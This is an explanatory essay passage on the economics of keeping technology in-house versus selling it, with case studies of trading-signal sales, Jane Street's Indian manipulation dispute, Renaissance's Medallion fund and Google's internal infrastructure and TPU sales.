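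The seller in Cespa's model also never trades on the information herself and always tells buyers the truth. Otherwise, buyers would have to worry that she was sending them a false signal so she could trade against them. Cespa cites work by Franklin Allen showing that a seller who has to prove her information is good may lose part of its value to intermediaries. This is Arrow's problem again, and it is worse for a trading signal than for a chemical process, because a buyer can visit a working plant, while a signal's good trading record may be luck.

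### Competing with one's own earlier sales

Cespa's main result concerns a signal that stays useful for two rounds of trading. A buyer in the first round still has the signal in the second, so to make another sale the seller has to offer a better one, which makes the first partly obsolete. A textbook publisher has the same problem when it releases a new edition while used copies of the old one are still in circulation.

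The seller does best by making the first signal vaguer than she otherwise would, so that it competes less with the second, and then selling a much more precise one. Prices in the second round are more accurate than if a single trader had kept the information, and the noise traders' orders move them less, so informed traders make less profit. Cespa finds the same pattern in numerical simulations with more than two rounds.

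An owner who trades on the information avoids this problem because she bears the whole cost of using it too quickly. A manufacturer can get similar protection by renting out its machines instead of selling them, but Cespa points out that information cannot be rented, since nobody can take it back. An AI developer can rent out access to its model through an API, which removes this reason for in-house use, at least if customers cannot learn enough from the model's answers to do without it.

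### When another trader does less harm

The crowding figures are calculated for traders who all have the same perfect information. Vives describes work by Douglas Foster and S. Viswanathan in which each trader has a different, imperfect signal about the same share. The less the signals have in common, the less the price reveals. The traders may hold back rather than race to trade first, each hoping to learn from the others' orders. This helps explain why many trading firms can make money at the same time. It also means a firm loses more by sharing its signal than when a competitor finds a different one.

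Competition can sometimes even help informed traders. Banerjee, Malikov and Prokopev (2025), in *Competition and Collusion Among Strategic Traders Who Face Uncertainty*, changed Kyle's model so that informed traders do not know how much uninformed trading to expect. When that uncertainty is large enough, one competing trader can expect to earn more than a whole group that coordinates its orders. When it is small, the usual result holds and the group does better by colluding. This result is theoretical and does not show how often uncertainty is large enough in real markets.

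Whether selling a signal is profitable also depends on how many firms already have it. Suppose two traders have it and each makes $471,000 in a single round. If one of them sells it to a third, each of the three will make about $289,000 from trading. With the fee, the seller could earn up to $577,000 in total, more than it made before. The other original holder bears much of the loss, as happened when one of two chemical producers licensed a third. Cespa cites a 1995 paper by Michael Fishman and Kathleen Hagerty with a similar result, in which selling information commits a trader to compete more aggressively against equally informed rivals.

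Crowding alone therefore gives a firm a reason to keep a signal that only it has, but not necessarily one that a competitor also has. A signal that both firms have is still hard to sell. The seller in this example has to collect at least 63 percent of the buyer's profit to break even, and it cannot easily observe that profit. The buyer could also pass the signal on. And a firm that keeps its own methods secret will rarely know whether a competitor has found the same pattern, so it may treat a signal they both have as exclusive.

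### Leaks, and what a trading firm can safely share

A leak costs the owner much more than a sale does, because the owner receives no fee. If an employee took the signal in the example to a competitor, the original firm's profit would fall from $1 million to $471,000. That loss is about nine times what the firm would lose by selling the signal for the competitor's entire profit. If trading were continuous, the firm would lose nearly all of its $1 million profit.

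Trade secret law may give the firm a claim against a competitor that took the signal. But a court case takes months or years, and by then trading by both firms may have eliminated the signal's profit. The firm therefore has good reason to tell each employee as little as possible, and to pay people who know its best signals enough to make them stay.

This reasoning does not apply to everything a trading firm builds. For example, if a firm published a program that finds mistakes in other programs, a competitor could use it to write more reliable software. But the competitor would not learn which shares to buy, and it would not push prices towards the values the first firm had predicted. The first firm would lose only the advantage of having better engineering tools than its competitors, and outside programmers might improve the program for free. It is therefore consistent for a firm to publish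 its tools while keeping its signals secret.

### The dispute over Jane Street's profits in India

A firm's profits are good evidence for the value of its secret technology only if the technology produced them. This can be hard to establish, as Jane Street's business in India shows. In July 2025 the Securities and Exchange Board of India (Sebi), the country's market regulator, issued an interim order accusing the firm of manipulating the Bank Nifty, an index of bank shares. According to Mint's *Jane Street seeks Sebi-NSE correspondence in market manipulation case*, Sebi alleges that Jane Street bought large quantities of the shares in the index, and futures on them, to hold the index up. Sebi also alleges that the firm built short positions at the same time in index options, whose value depends on the level of the index.

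This would be a different business from the one in Kyle's model, because a manipulator moves the price away from the true value, while Kyle's informed trader profits by moving the price towards it. Vives notes that the equilibrium in Kyle's model rules out profiting from manipulation, because the trader would lose at least as much when it reversed its position. But if two markets are linked, a trader that pushes up an index in one can accept a loss there if it has a larger bet in the other.

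According to Sebi figures reported in The New Indian Express' *SAT postpones Jane Street hearing to Feb '25*, Jane Street made 444 billion rupees on index options from January 2023 to March 2025 and lost 77 billion on shares and futures, for a net profit of 367 billion. This pattern would be expected from manipulation but does not prove it, because a firm that exploits genuine price differences between two markets will also often lose in one and gain more in the other.

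Sebi called about 48 billion rupees ($567 million) unlawful, around 13 percent of Jane Street's net profit in the period. Even if Sebi is right about all of it, most of the profit lies outside the amount it has so far ordered the firm to give up. But Republic World's *Securities Appellate Tribunal Directs SEBI to Justify Denial of Documents* (2025) reports that Sebi told the tribunal hearing the firm's appeal that its final order might be "much wider".

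India also had an unusually large amount of the uninformed trading that Kyle's informed trader profits from. The Telegraph India's *SAT halts Jane Street hearing, seeks Sebi’s reply on withheld documents* cites Sebi research which found that 91 percent of individual traders in futures and options lost money in the financial year to March 2025, with combined losses of more than a trillion rupees. Jane Street was not necessarily on the other side of those trades. But in Kyle's formula a trader's profit rises in proportion to σu, so the same signal would earn far more in such a market than in one with few uninformed traders. Some of an algorithm's apparent value may therefore come from using it where there are many uninformed traders.

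Jane Street denies the charge and repeated its denial before the tribunal in October 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026). Its lawyers rely on two reviews from late 2024, by the National Stock Exchange and Sebi's own surveillance department, which reportedly found no evidence that the firm had moved the index to benefit its options. By the firm's account, the reviews covered 16 and 17 of the 27 months Sebi later examined, so they would not clear it for the whole period. The lawyers also said they believed that a hedge fund based in the United Arab Emirates had complained to Sebi and prompted the new investigation.

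Sebi lifted its ban on Jane Street's trading in July 2025, after the firm deposited the disputed money, but Republic World reported in September that the firm was still staying out of the Indian market. In its appeal, Jane Street is seeking detailed records of orders and of the traders on the other side of its deals. Sebi says these records are irrelevant because it has not alleged collusion. Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* reports that the tribunal has heard both sides and reserved its order on that request. Sebi says its case is still at the investigative stage, so neither the regulator nor the tribunal has decided whether the profits came from better predictions or from manipulation.

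## Medallion: a fund that no longer needed outside money

Jane Street has no outside investors. Renaissance Technologies now runs Medallion in much the same way, but the fund began with clients' money and took 17 years to stop using it.

### From clients' fund to staff fund

Jim Simons left academia in the late 1970s to trade currencies and commodities. *Simons at Renaissance Cracks Code, Doubling Assets*, a 2007 Bloomberg profile by Teitelbaum, describes some of the simple trading rules used early on. The mathematician James Ax and his researchers bet against a futures contract if it opened well above its previous close and bought it if it opened well below. By 1988 investors wanted to put money into Ax's trading account, so he and Simons set up a fund and named it Medallion, after the mathematics medals they had won.

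Ax's rules soon stopped working. By April 1989 the fund had fallen about 30 percent from its peak, and Ax left after a dispute with Simons over whether to stop trading. Elwyn Berlekamp, a mathematician who had consulted for the business, spent six months rebuilding the trading system with Simons and two colleagues, and the fund switched to shorter-term trades. The fund made 55.9 percent after fees in 1990 and between 34 and 40 percent in each of the next three years.

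In 1993 Renaissance stopped accepting new money from outsiders. Existing clients could stay, but Simons eventually raised the fees to 5 percent of assets and 44 percent of profits, when the usual hedge fund charged 2 percent and 20 percent. (Teitelbaum gives the share of profits as 36 percent in 2007, so it may have varied.)

Institutional Investor reported at the end of 2005 that only employees, former employees and their families would be able to invest in Medallion from 2006. Renaissance had been returning money to outsiders for years, and it now asked its staff to buy out the remaining outside investors. Later accounts date the buyout to 2005 or 2006, probably because the firm decided on it in one year and carried it out in the next. Mark Silber, the chief financial officer, said the aim was to keep returns high by limiting the fund's size. Medallion then held $5.4 billion.

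Renaissance also keeps the fund from growing by paying out nearly all its profits. Whyte (2020), in *Famed Medallion Fund “Stretches . . . Explanation to the Limit,” Professor Claims*, reports that Medallion stayed at about $10 billion from 2010 to 2018 while making more than 29 percent after fees every year. At 29 percent a year, $10 billion would grow to $99 billion in nine years if the profits stayed in the fund. Outsiders cannot be sure of the fund's size, and Rekenthaler (2017), in *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other*, puts it at $3.5 billion.

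### How much the fund made

The most widely quoted figures for Medallion's returns come from *The Man Who Solved the Market*, a 2019 book by Gregory Zuckerman of the Wall Street Journal. The fund averaged about 66 percent a year before fees and 39 percent after fees from 1988 to 2018. At its highest fee rates, Renaissance would have taken 5 percentage points of the 66 and then 44 percent of the remaining 61, leaving investors about 34 percent. Investors kept 39 percent, which suggests that they paid lower fees in some years.

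The finance professor Bradford Cornell examined these returns in a short paper and found no convincing explanation for them. He calculated that $100 invested in the fund at the start of 1988 would have grown to $398.7 million by the end of 2018, before fees, compared with $1,910 in the American stock market. Even an investor who knew in advance each month whether shares would beat Treasury bills, and always held the better of the two, would have ended up with only $331,288.

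Cornell's total works out to 63.3 percent a year, rather than the average return of 66.1 percent, because the returns varied. The more returns vary, the further the compound rate falls below the average. CXO Advisory gives their standard deviation, a measure of how far they typically strayed from the average, as 31.7 percentage points. Suppose a fund makes 34.4 percent one year and 97.8 percent the next, one standard deviation below and above the average. Its average return is 66.1 percent, but $100 grows to $134.40 and then to $265.84, about what a steady 63 percent a year would produce.

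No investor could have earned that compound rate, because the fund kept paying out its profits. If $10 million had stayed in Medallion from the beginning, it would have grown to about $40 trillion before fees. The Economist's *How Jim Simons became the most successful investor of all time*, a review of Zuckerman's book, puts the fund's trading profits over the whole period at $100 billion. Guo and Liu (2024), in *Is the annualized compounded return of Medallion over 35%?*, dispute compounding the yearly figures and estimate that the compound return before fees was probably under 35 percent. Because Medallion's investors mostly had to put their profits elsewhere, the simple average is a better guide than the compound rate to what Renaissance's methods earned on the money in the fund.

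Renaissance declined to comment on Cornell's paper, but earlier figures are consistent with Zuckerman's. Teitelbaum, who had seen some of the fund's annual reports, gives a return of 38.5 percent a year after fees from the end of 1989 to 2006. According to Oster and Burton, Simons said the US Securities and Exchange Commission studied the firm after Bernard Madoff's fraud came to light in 2008 and found nothing wrong.

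### Millions of small bets

A US Senate subcommittee that investigated Renaissance's tax arrangements in 2014 also revealed how often the firm traded. Renaissance averaged 26 million to 39 million trades a year, many lasting only seconds, according to the subcommittee's report as cited in Institutional Investor's *The Secret to Medallion’s Returns*. Zuckerman writes that Medallion also held some positions for a week or two.

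Robert Mercer, a former co-chief executive, reportedly told a friend that the fund was right on 50.75 percent of its trades. To see how such a small edge could be so profitable, suppose that each trade wins or loses $1 and that the results are independent of one another. The average profit is then 1.5 cents per trade:

| Number of trades | Expected profit | Typical deviation due to luck |
|---|---|---|
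| 100 | $1.50 | $10 |
| 10,000 | $150 | $100 |
| 1 million | $15,000 | $1,000 |
| 30 million | $450,000 | $5,500 |

If trades were independent, luck would matter far more than skill after 100 of them, but a loss would be practically impossible after 30 million. Real trades are not fully independent, because many positions can fall together. In August 2007, when funds with similar models were selling the same shares, Medallion's value swung sharply, though it still gained 3.9 percent that month.

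The same arithmetic shows why a fund like this cannot simply place larger bets. If each trade wins or loses 1 percent of the sum invested, the average gain is 1.5 cents on every $100. If a larger order raised the price of a $100 share by 2 cents as the fund bought it, the average trade would lose money. The finance professor Campbell Harvey, who commented on Cornell's paper, told Whyte that Renaissance must be exceptionally good at trading cheaply, though he was guessing.

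Short-lived patterns also leave little time to buy. Suppose investors trade $100 million of a company's shares in a day of six and a half hours, and a fund can account for 5 percent of that trading without moving the price much. If a pattern lasts ten minutes, the fund can invest about $128,000. If it lasts 20 trading days, the fund can invest $100 million. The Economist notes that mispricing is greater over short periods, so an algorithm has a better chance of being right but can invest less money.

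Insiders told Zuckerman that Renaissance tries to trade a pattern "to capacity", moving the price enough that other firms cannot spot the pattern. In Kyle's model with one round of trading, a lone trader earns the most by stopping when the price is halfway to the asset's true value. A fund that trades past that point gives up some profit on that trade but may keep the pattern to itself for longer.

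### Borrowed money and the tax dispute

Peter Brown, then co-chief executive, told the subcommittee that without borrowing, the firm's models "produce modest returns with very low volatility". Renaissance could borrow $17 for every dollar of its own, according to the subcommittee, though that ratio may not have applied to the whole fund all the time. With $18 invested for each dollar of investors' money, a gain of 3.7 percent on the total would produce a return of 66 percent, before interest, but a loss of 5.6 percent would wipe the investors out. Lenders will offer such terms only to a fund whose returns are very steady.

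Zuckerman told Whyte that "ample and cheap leverage" was an overlooked reason for Medallion's success. Leverage also reduced the fund's need for clients. A fund's capacity limits the total size of its trades, however they are financed, so a fund that can borrow heavily reaches that limit with much less money from investors. Banks charge interest on their loans but take no share of the profits.

The subcommittee was mainly interested in taxes. The United States taxes gains on assets held for more than a year at a lower rate than short-term gains, which face the regular rates. Renaissance's funds used structured financial products, contracts that an investor can hold for more than a year while the underlying positions change all day. In testimony published by the Tax Policy Center, a tax expert assessing whether the resulting gains were long-term or short-term pointed out that the funds made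 more than 100,000 trades a day.

At hypothetical tax rates of 20 percent on long-term gains and 40 percent on short-term ones, an investor would keep $80 million of a $100 million profit if it was taxed as a long-term gain and $60 million if it was taxed as a short-term one. Medallion's value to its owners therefore depended on borrowing and taxes as well as on how accurately its algorithms predicted prices.

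### When clients become too expensive

The earlier example of capacity also applies at Medallion's scale. Suppose a fund's return before fees is 80 percent minus 4 percentage points for each $1 billion invested. With $5 billion it makes 60 percent, or $3 billion. With $10 billion it makes 40 percent, or $4 billion, which is the most it can make. With $15 billion the return falls to 20 percent and the profit to $3 billion, and with $20 billion there is no profit.

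If an outsider has supplied $1 billion of a $10 billion fund, that money earns 40 percent a year before fees. The firm takes 5 percentage points and then 44 percent of the remaining 35, which leaves the outsider 19.6 percent (35% × 0.56), or $196 million a year. The insiders could have had that $196 million if they had supplied the $1 billion themselves, though their net gain would be somewhat smaller because they could have invested their $1 billion elsewhere.

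The next table compares what insiders would make, including fees, if they ran the fund alone and if they took enough outside money to bring it to $10 billion.

| Insiders' own money | Insiders' income alone | Insiders' income with outsiders filling the fund |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $1.44 billion | $2.43 billion |
| $5 billion | $3.00 billion | $3.02 billion |
| $8 billion | $3.84 billion | $3.61 billion |
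| $10 billion | $4.00 billion | no room for outsiders |

Insiders with $2 billion in the fund would gain about $1 billion a year by taking clients. With $5 billion, filling the fund with clients' money would make almost no difference to them. With $8 billion, clients would cost them about $230 million a year. Once the insiders have more than about $6.6 billion, which fills only two-thirds of the fund, even a small amount of clients' money reduces the return on the insiders' own money by more than the clients pay in fees.

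Renaissance made its decisions in the order this reasoning would predict. It took clients when it was small, closed the fund to new ones after several very good years, raised its fees, and removed the remaining outsiders once the staff had enough money to replace theirs. The clients' fees helped the staff build up that money. At a return of 40 percent, a client with $100 million in the fund would pay $20.4 million a year in fees, which would exceed the original investment after five years. AI developers still need investors to pay for their computers, so they are closer to the table's first row.

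Even while it depended on clients' money, Renaissance sold them only shares in the results of its trading, never the algorithms.

### Why not charge clients more?

*Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets* (2004), by Jonathan Berk and Richard Green, assumes that a manager finds it harder to beat the market as the fund grows. In this model, investors compete to put money with managers who have done well, until they expect no more after fees than they could get from an index fund, which tracks the market. Clients of skilled managers therefore earn ordinary returns, and the managers collect all the extra profit from their skill.

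Applied to the invented fund, with an index fund that returns 10 percent, the model gives these results. If the manager charges 2 percent of assets, money pours in until the fund reaches $17 billion. It then makes 12 percent before fees, clients get 10 percent, and the manager collects only $340 million. If the manager charges 35 percent of assets, clients stop at $8.75 billion. The fund makes 45 percent, clients still get 10 percent, and the manager collects $3.06 billion. (Berk and Green also let the manager put surplus money into an index, so a low fee on a very large fund can bring in just as much.)

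An owner with $8.75 billion of its own money in the fund would make $3.94 billion. The same money would have earned $875 million in the index fund, so the rent is again $3.06 billion. If the fee is right, then, the owner earns the same rent whether the money is its own or outside investors'.

Medallion's clients were earning far more than ordinary returns even after the high fees, so they were collecting part of the rent. Limiting the fund's size had kept new money from driving those returns down to ordinary levels. Renaissance could have raised its fees again, but the right fee would have been hard to set. A flat fee of 35 percent of assets would have caused clients heavy losses in a bad year, and because they could not inspect the firm's methods, they would have had to take its word for how much it expected to make. The staff were better placed to judge the risk.

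Renaissance continued to charge fees after only insiders remained, which Rekenthaler finds puzzling because employees were in effect taxing themselves. One explanation is that they had different amounts invested. A fee on everyone's profits, used to pay staff, moves money from people with large holdings, including former employees, to current staff who may have little in the fund. A new researcher can then earn something from Medallion before having much money to invest in it.

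### Keeping the people who know

Paying staff from the fund's profits also helped protect its secrets. Harvey told Whyte that ideas usually leak from hedge funds because employees leave, and that Medallion's good ideas had lasted so long because its people stayed. Teitelbaum reports that 80 to 85 employees owned the firm in 2007 and that everyone, including the cleaners, received a percentage of the profits.

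Simons encouraged new hires at Renaissance to read computer files on the firm's past strategies, both successful and unsuccessful, and he wanted staff to know what their colleagues were working on. This made it easier for researchers to build on one another's work, but anyone who left could take a lot of knowledge with them.

Renaissance went to court over two researchers, Alexander Belopolsky and Pavel Volfbeyn, accusing them of taking trade secrets, which they denied. It had fired them in 2003 after they refused to sign non-compete contracts. A court decision in July 2007 briefly described three strategies the firm had explored, including one that used records of orders waiting to trade on the stock exchanges. Even with heavy redactions, the lawsuit gave competitors clues they would not otherwise have had, so high pay probably protected the firm's secrets better than going to court.

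### What Renaissance sold to outsiders instead

Renaissance opened the Renaissance Institutional Equities Fund (RIEF) to outsiders in August 2005, a few months before its staff bought out Medallion's remaining clients. RIEF invests in American shares and keeps them for months or longer, whereas Medallion replaced its holdings dozens of times a year. Simons said RIEF could theoretically manage up to $100 billion. By September 2007 it had $25.6 billion, about four times as much as Medallion, even though Renaissance had limited new investments to $1.5 billion a month.

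The two funds' returns have sometimes been close and sometimes very far apart:

| Year | Medallion | RIEF |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | +82.4% | −16% |
| 2016 | +25% | +21.5% |
| 2020 | +76% | −22.6% |

The 2016 figures come from Rekenthaler, and Medallion's may be too low, because Whyte reports more than 29 percent for that year. The other figures come from Institutional Investor, which also calculated that RIEF returned 8.05 percent a year from its launch to the end of 2020, compared with 9.6 percent for the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Oster and Burton report that Medallion's average was still almost 40 percent a year after fees through 2023.

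These results raise the suspicion that Renaissance kept its best product for insiders and used Medallion's reputation to sell outsiders something worse. A Medallion investor told Institutional Investor that the same senior managers ran both funds with the same software, but that there was otherwise no reason to expect similar returns. RIEF held shares for six months to a year, so its models could not adjust quickly when the pandemic moved prices in ways unlike anything in their historical data. Medallion traded faster and borrowed more, which helped it profit when the market recovered.

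He had an interest in defending the arrangement, but the limits on Medallion's capacity support what he said. If RIEF's $25.6 billion had gone into Medallion in 2007, the fund would have grown from about $6 billion to more than $31 billion. In the invented example, a fund that large would be far beyond the size at which it stops making money. Only a slower strategy, which can build up its positions over weeks, could have absorbed that much money.

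Staff took every place in Medallion because they controlled the fund and had enough money to fill it. A $10 billion fund would have had room for some clients, so capacity does not explain their exclusion, and the staff did keep the better product for themselves. But RIEF's poor returns are not good evidence that Renaissance withheld a strategy that would have worked at RIEF's size. Better evidence would be a profitable strategy that could have taken more money but that the firm kept out of its funds for outside investors, and neither Teitelbaum nor Whyte reports one.

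RIEF's stated capacity of $100 billion was also less impressive than it sounds, because a strategy that follows the market fairly closely can take a lot of money. The comparison with the S&P 500 does not adjust for the risk RIEF took, but on returns alone, its clients would have done better in an index fund. Renaissance was therefore collecting fees for a strategy that had earned its clients no rent.

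## Google's internal infrastructure: technology worth most inside one firm

Renaissance shut clients out of Medallion partly because the fund could use only a limited amount of money. Google's data-processing software had no such limit, since a bank could have installed a copy in 2004 without making Google's own copy work any worse. Google still kept the software to itself, along with most of what it built to run its data centres, and began selling some of this technology only years later.

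### What Google built for itself

To answer searches quickly, a search engine needs an index that lists the web pages containing each word. Building the index means reading every page, which would take a single computer far too long. Google spread the work over thousands of cheap computers, so many that some were always broken.

*The Google File System* (Ghemawat, Gobioff and Leung, 2003) described how the company stored data on such machines. The system cut each file into 64-megabyte blocks and kept several copies of each, usually three, on different machines, so one broken machine did not destroy any data. In 2003 Google's largest installation held hundreds of terabytes on more than a thousand machines.

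A year later, Dean and Ghemawat (2004), in *MapReduce*, explained how Google processed the data. If a programmer wants to count how often each word occurs in a large collection of web pages, she writes two short functions. The map function reads a page and outputs each word with the number 1. MapReduce groups the 1s for each word, and the reduce function adds them up. MapReduce also divides the pages among the machines, moves the intermediate results and repeats any work that a broken machine fails to finish. A programmer who has never run a program on more than one machine can therefore use two thousand.

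Google often split a job into 200,000 map tasks and 5,000 reduce tasks on 2,000 machines. Each machine had about 100 map tasks, so if one broke, the others could quickly divide up its work. During one job, network maintenance cut off groups of 80 machines for several minutes at a time, and the job still finished.

A slow machine can also hold up a job, because the job ends only when its last task does. One software fault slowed the affected machines more than a hundredfold. When a job is nearly finished, MapReduce therefore starts second copies of the remaining tasks on other machines and uses whichever copy finishes first. This typically increases the computing resources a job uses by no more than a few percent. In Dean and Ghemawat's test, a sorting program took 44 percent longer without the second copies.

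Google built other systems for the same machines. Bigtable, which it described in a 2006 paper, stores very large tables across many computers. Spanner, the subject of a 2012 paper, is a database that keeps records consistent across distant data centres. Borg assigns programs to machines, and Google used it for about a decade before publishing a paper on it in 2015.

The Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) is a chip that Google designed for neural networks, the type of program behind speech recognition and today's AI models. Google started using it in 2015 and announced it in 2016. According to TechSpot's *Google is spending billions*, Jeff Dean, a co-inventor of MapReduce, traces the chip to his 2013 estimate that Google would need twice as many computers if 100 million people used a new speech recognition system for a few minutes a day. At three minutes each, an average of about 208,000 people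 would be talking to the system at any moment, with more at busy times. A chip that did this one job cheaply would save Google from buying many of those computers.

### Why Google gained so much from its own use

Since crowding does not affect software like MapReduce, Google must have had other reasons for keeping it in-house. One was its own demand for the software, which was already large and growing quickly. In 2004 it ran more than a thousand MapReduce jobs a day. High Scalability's *Paper: MapReduce* reproduces the abstract of a later version of the article, which gives an average of 100,000 jobs and more than 20 petabytes of data a day. Use had grown up to a hundredfold without outside customers.

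If a hypothetical firm spends $10 billion a year on computing, a program that cuts the bill by 1 percent saves it $100 million a year. The firm needs no sales or customer support staff to get that saving.

Suppose the program would also save other firms 1 percent of their computing bills, and that they would pay half of the saving for it. Turning it into a product takes 100 engineers, who cost $50 million a year, and sales and support take 30 percent of revenue. The seller needs $71 million a year in revenue to break even, so its customers' computing bills must total $14 billion a year.

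The firm does not lose its own $100 million saving by selling the program, so the sale does not have to replace it. But the same 100 engineers might be able to find another 1 percent saving inside the firm. The sale then has to earn as much as that second saving, which depends on the size of the firm's own bill:

| Firm's computing bill | Value of another 1% saving | Revenue the sale must bring in | Customers' total computing bills |
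|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $10 million | $71 million | $14 billion |
| $10 billion | $100 million | $143 million | $29 billion |
| $50 billion | $500 million | $714 million | $143 billion |

In the first row, another saving would be worth less than the engineers cost, so the sale only has to cover its own costs. In the other two rows, the firm needs customers who together spend almost three times as much on computing as it does. Google would have struggled to find those customers when few companies used computers on its scale.

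But the firm could hire another 100 engineers and do both. The sale would then have to bring in only $71 million, however large the firm's own bill. The higher figures apply only if people who can do the work are scarce. That is plausible for systems that only Google's staff had used, since new hires would have to learn them first.

The amounts are now much larger than in the example. Alphabet, Google's parent company, said in its *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026) that it expected capital expenditure of $180 billion to $190 billion in 2026. Nearly all of that spending in the first quarter went on servers, data centres and networks. One percent of the midpoint, $185 billion, is $1.85 billion.

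### Software that depended on other software

Google could not easily have sold MapReduce on its own. The software relied on the Google File System to store its input and on a separate scheduling system to assign its tasks to machines. Where possible, it ran each task on a machine that already held a copy of the data, which reduced network traffic. A customer who bought MapReduce would also have needed Google's file system and scheduler, or substitutes for them.

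Google had also designed these systems around its own needs. *The Google File System* explains that Google based the design on the programs it was running and expected to run, which did not fit some assumptions behind earlier file systems. Dean and Ghemawat wrote that their version of MapReduce suited large groups of cheap computers on an ordinary network, and that other kinds of machine might need a different version. A bank with one large, reliable computer would have gained little from protection against failures it rarely had.

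### Search rivals and other possible buyers

Cheaper computing also helped Google compete with other search engines. Suppose a search engine earns 3 cents from advertising on each search and spends 1 cent on computing. If better software halves the computing cost, the profit per search rises from 2 cents to 2.5 cents. Or the company can still spend 1 cent and do twice as much computing, perhaps by searching more pages, and attract users with better results. A rival that bought the software could do the same, and Google would lose that advantage.

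This is the rent dissipation effect from the chemical industry, but only a few buyers would have caused it. A bank or an airline that used Google's software to process its data more efficiently would not have taken any searches from Google. Competition in search was therefore a reason to refuse the software only to other search engines. It might have justified refusing everyone if Google had feared that a rival would get the software through another customer.

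Google published papers explaining how its internal systems worked, which is evidence that secrecy was not its main reason for keeping them in-house. A trading firm would never publish a profitable signal. Google's rivals still had to write the software and learn to run it, and in Borg's case Google had a head start of about ten years. The cost of turning the software into a product and the savings available inside Google explain more of its behaviour than secrecy does.

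### Publishing the design but keeping the code

A firm that publishes a design but keeps the code private avoids the cost of supporting customers. It can also gain a reputation that helps it hire engineers. However, it gives up control over what outsiders build from the design.

Programmers outside Google built Hadoop, a free system for storing and processing data across many machines. *The Two Papers That Created Big Data*, a post on the personal blog nazquadri.dev, traces Hadoop and much of the data-processing industry to Google's 2003 and 2004 papers. Google had used the ideas first, but Hadoop became the common standard. Companies wrote their programs for Hadoop, and engineers learned it instead of Google's own software.

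A free substitute limits what an inventor can charge later. If MapReduce would save a company $10 million a year and Hadoop saves it $8 million, the company will pay at most $2 million a year for MapReduce. It will pay less if it has to rewrite its existing programs. Google could have avoided this by releasing its own code before Hadoop caught on, but it would first have had to separate that code from its other internal systems.

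Google kept Borg internal but later released Kubernetes, which does roughly the same job for other companies, as open source, so anyone could use and change it. By then Google was renting out computers, and it could profit from a free program that made those computers easier to use. A company that manages its software with Kubernetes can move from another cloud provider to Google with less rewriting. It can also leave Google more easily, but a provider with a small share of the market has fewer customers to lose than to gain.

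### From renting TPUs to selling them

Google eventually sold access to several technologies it had kept in-house. It offered versions of its databases as the cloud services Cloud Bigtable and Cloud Spanner. It also began renting out its TPUs through Google Cloud, after first using them only for its own products. Customers could use the chips while Google kept the hardware in its data centres and did not share its other internal systems.

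In October 2025 Anthropic announced plans to use up to one million more TPUs. According to ITPro's *Anthropic pens multi-gigawatt TPU deal with Google and Broadcom*, the chips would need more than a gigawatt of electricity. In April 2026 Anthropic signed another agreement for capacity that would start to come online in 2027. CNBC put that capacity at 3.5 gigawatts.

Only part of the 2025 agreement appears to have been for rental. According to estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reported in ServerNews' Russian-language article *Anthropic купит сотни тысяч ИИ-ускорителей Google TPU напрямую у Broadcom*, Anthropic would buy about 400,000 chips for around $10 billion from Broadcom, which helps Google design TPUs, and run them at sites Anthropic controlled. It would rent the other 600,000 from Google Cloud for about $42 billion. That is about $25,000 per chip bought and $70,000 per chip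 rented, though the rent also covers buildings, electricity and upkeep.

*Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (Ghoshal, 2026) reports that Google itself first delivered TPUs to customers' data centres in the second quarter of 2026. The deliveries brought in little revenue at first, and Google still kept most of its TPUs for its own work or for rental. *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026) reports that by the third quarter, sales of TPU systems had become "a meaningful contributor" to Google's cloud revenue growth. Google had also arranged for Oracle and another infrastructure company, Crux AI, to offer the systems.

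IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies* reports one analyst's forecast of TPU sales. Brian Nowak of Morgan Stanley expected Google to sell 0.3 gigawatts of TPU systems in the second half of 2026 and 3.2 gigawatts in 2027. If each chip used as much power as those in Anthropic's 2025 plan, 0.3 gigawatts would be somewhat fewer than 300,000 chips. Nowak forecast sales of $84 billion in 2027. At the 30 percent gross margin he assumed, Google would make about $25 billion before research and other overheads.

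### A business to sell through

When Google designed the first TPU, selling it would have meant building a sales operation from scratch. By 2026, its cloud division had revenue of $30.7 billion in one quarter. Haranas reports that Google had more than 100 significant TPU customers, who start by renting the chips in its cloud. Renting lets a company test the chip on its own programs before deciding whether to buy a whole system.

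Two of the customers are trading firms. Alphabet named Hudson River Trading in April, and TechSpot reports that Citadel Securities runs important research programs on TPUs at 30 percent lower cost and up to four times the speed. Each firm can use the same type of chip as its competitors and still keep its trading signals secret. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, said that customers in capital markets had asked for TPUs in their own data centres, an arrangement that firms have reason to prefer if they guard their algorithms closely.

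Selling to outsiders still took engineering work. Many AI developers use PyTorch, a set of software tools created by Meta, but Google had built its TPU software around its own alternative, JAX. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers* reported new versions of two widely used programs for running AI models on TPUs. Developers can now use them with PyTorch, mostly without rewriting their code. As with Hadoop, outsiders had settled on a standard Google did not control, but this time Google adapted its product to it.

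Google has also been slow to sign contracts. SemiAnalysis estimated that it could take up to three years to go from first discussions with a supplier or customer to a signed general agreement. Smaller cloud companies can move faster, but Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has invested in many of them. SemiAnalysis argued that this gives them a strong reason not to install competing hardware. *Google reportedly ramps up TPU push to court Nvidia-backed cloud providers* (Chen, 2026) describes Google's efforts to win over these companies.

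Google is also helping to create customers for its TPUs. TechSpot reports that Google guaranteed $3.2 billion of financing for a group of data centres in New York State, whose developers plan to rent TPU computing to Anthropic. Google has also agreed a $5 billion deal with the investment firm Blackstone to set up a new cloud company. These commitments are part of the cost of selling TPUs, and Google could lose money on them if demand falls short.

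### Nvidia's margins

Google could offer a lower price because Nvidia charged so much. TechSpot puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at more than 90 percent. Google pays Broadcom a margin on each TPU, but SemiAnalysis judged this better than paying Nvidia's margin on an entire system, including processors, network equipment and cables.

SemiAnalysis estimated that an Ironwood chip, Google's seventh-generation TPU, costs about 44 percent less to own and run than the equivalent Nvidia chip in a GB200 server. Ironwood's peak performance is about 10 percent lower. A customer renting the chip from Google may pay about 30 percent less per hour than for the Nvidia chip.

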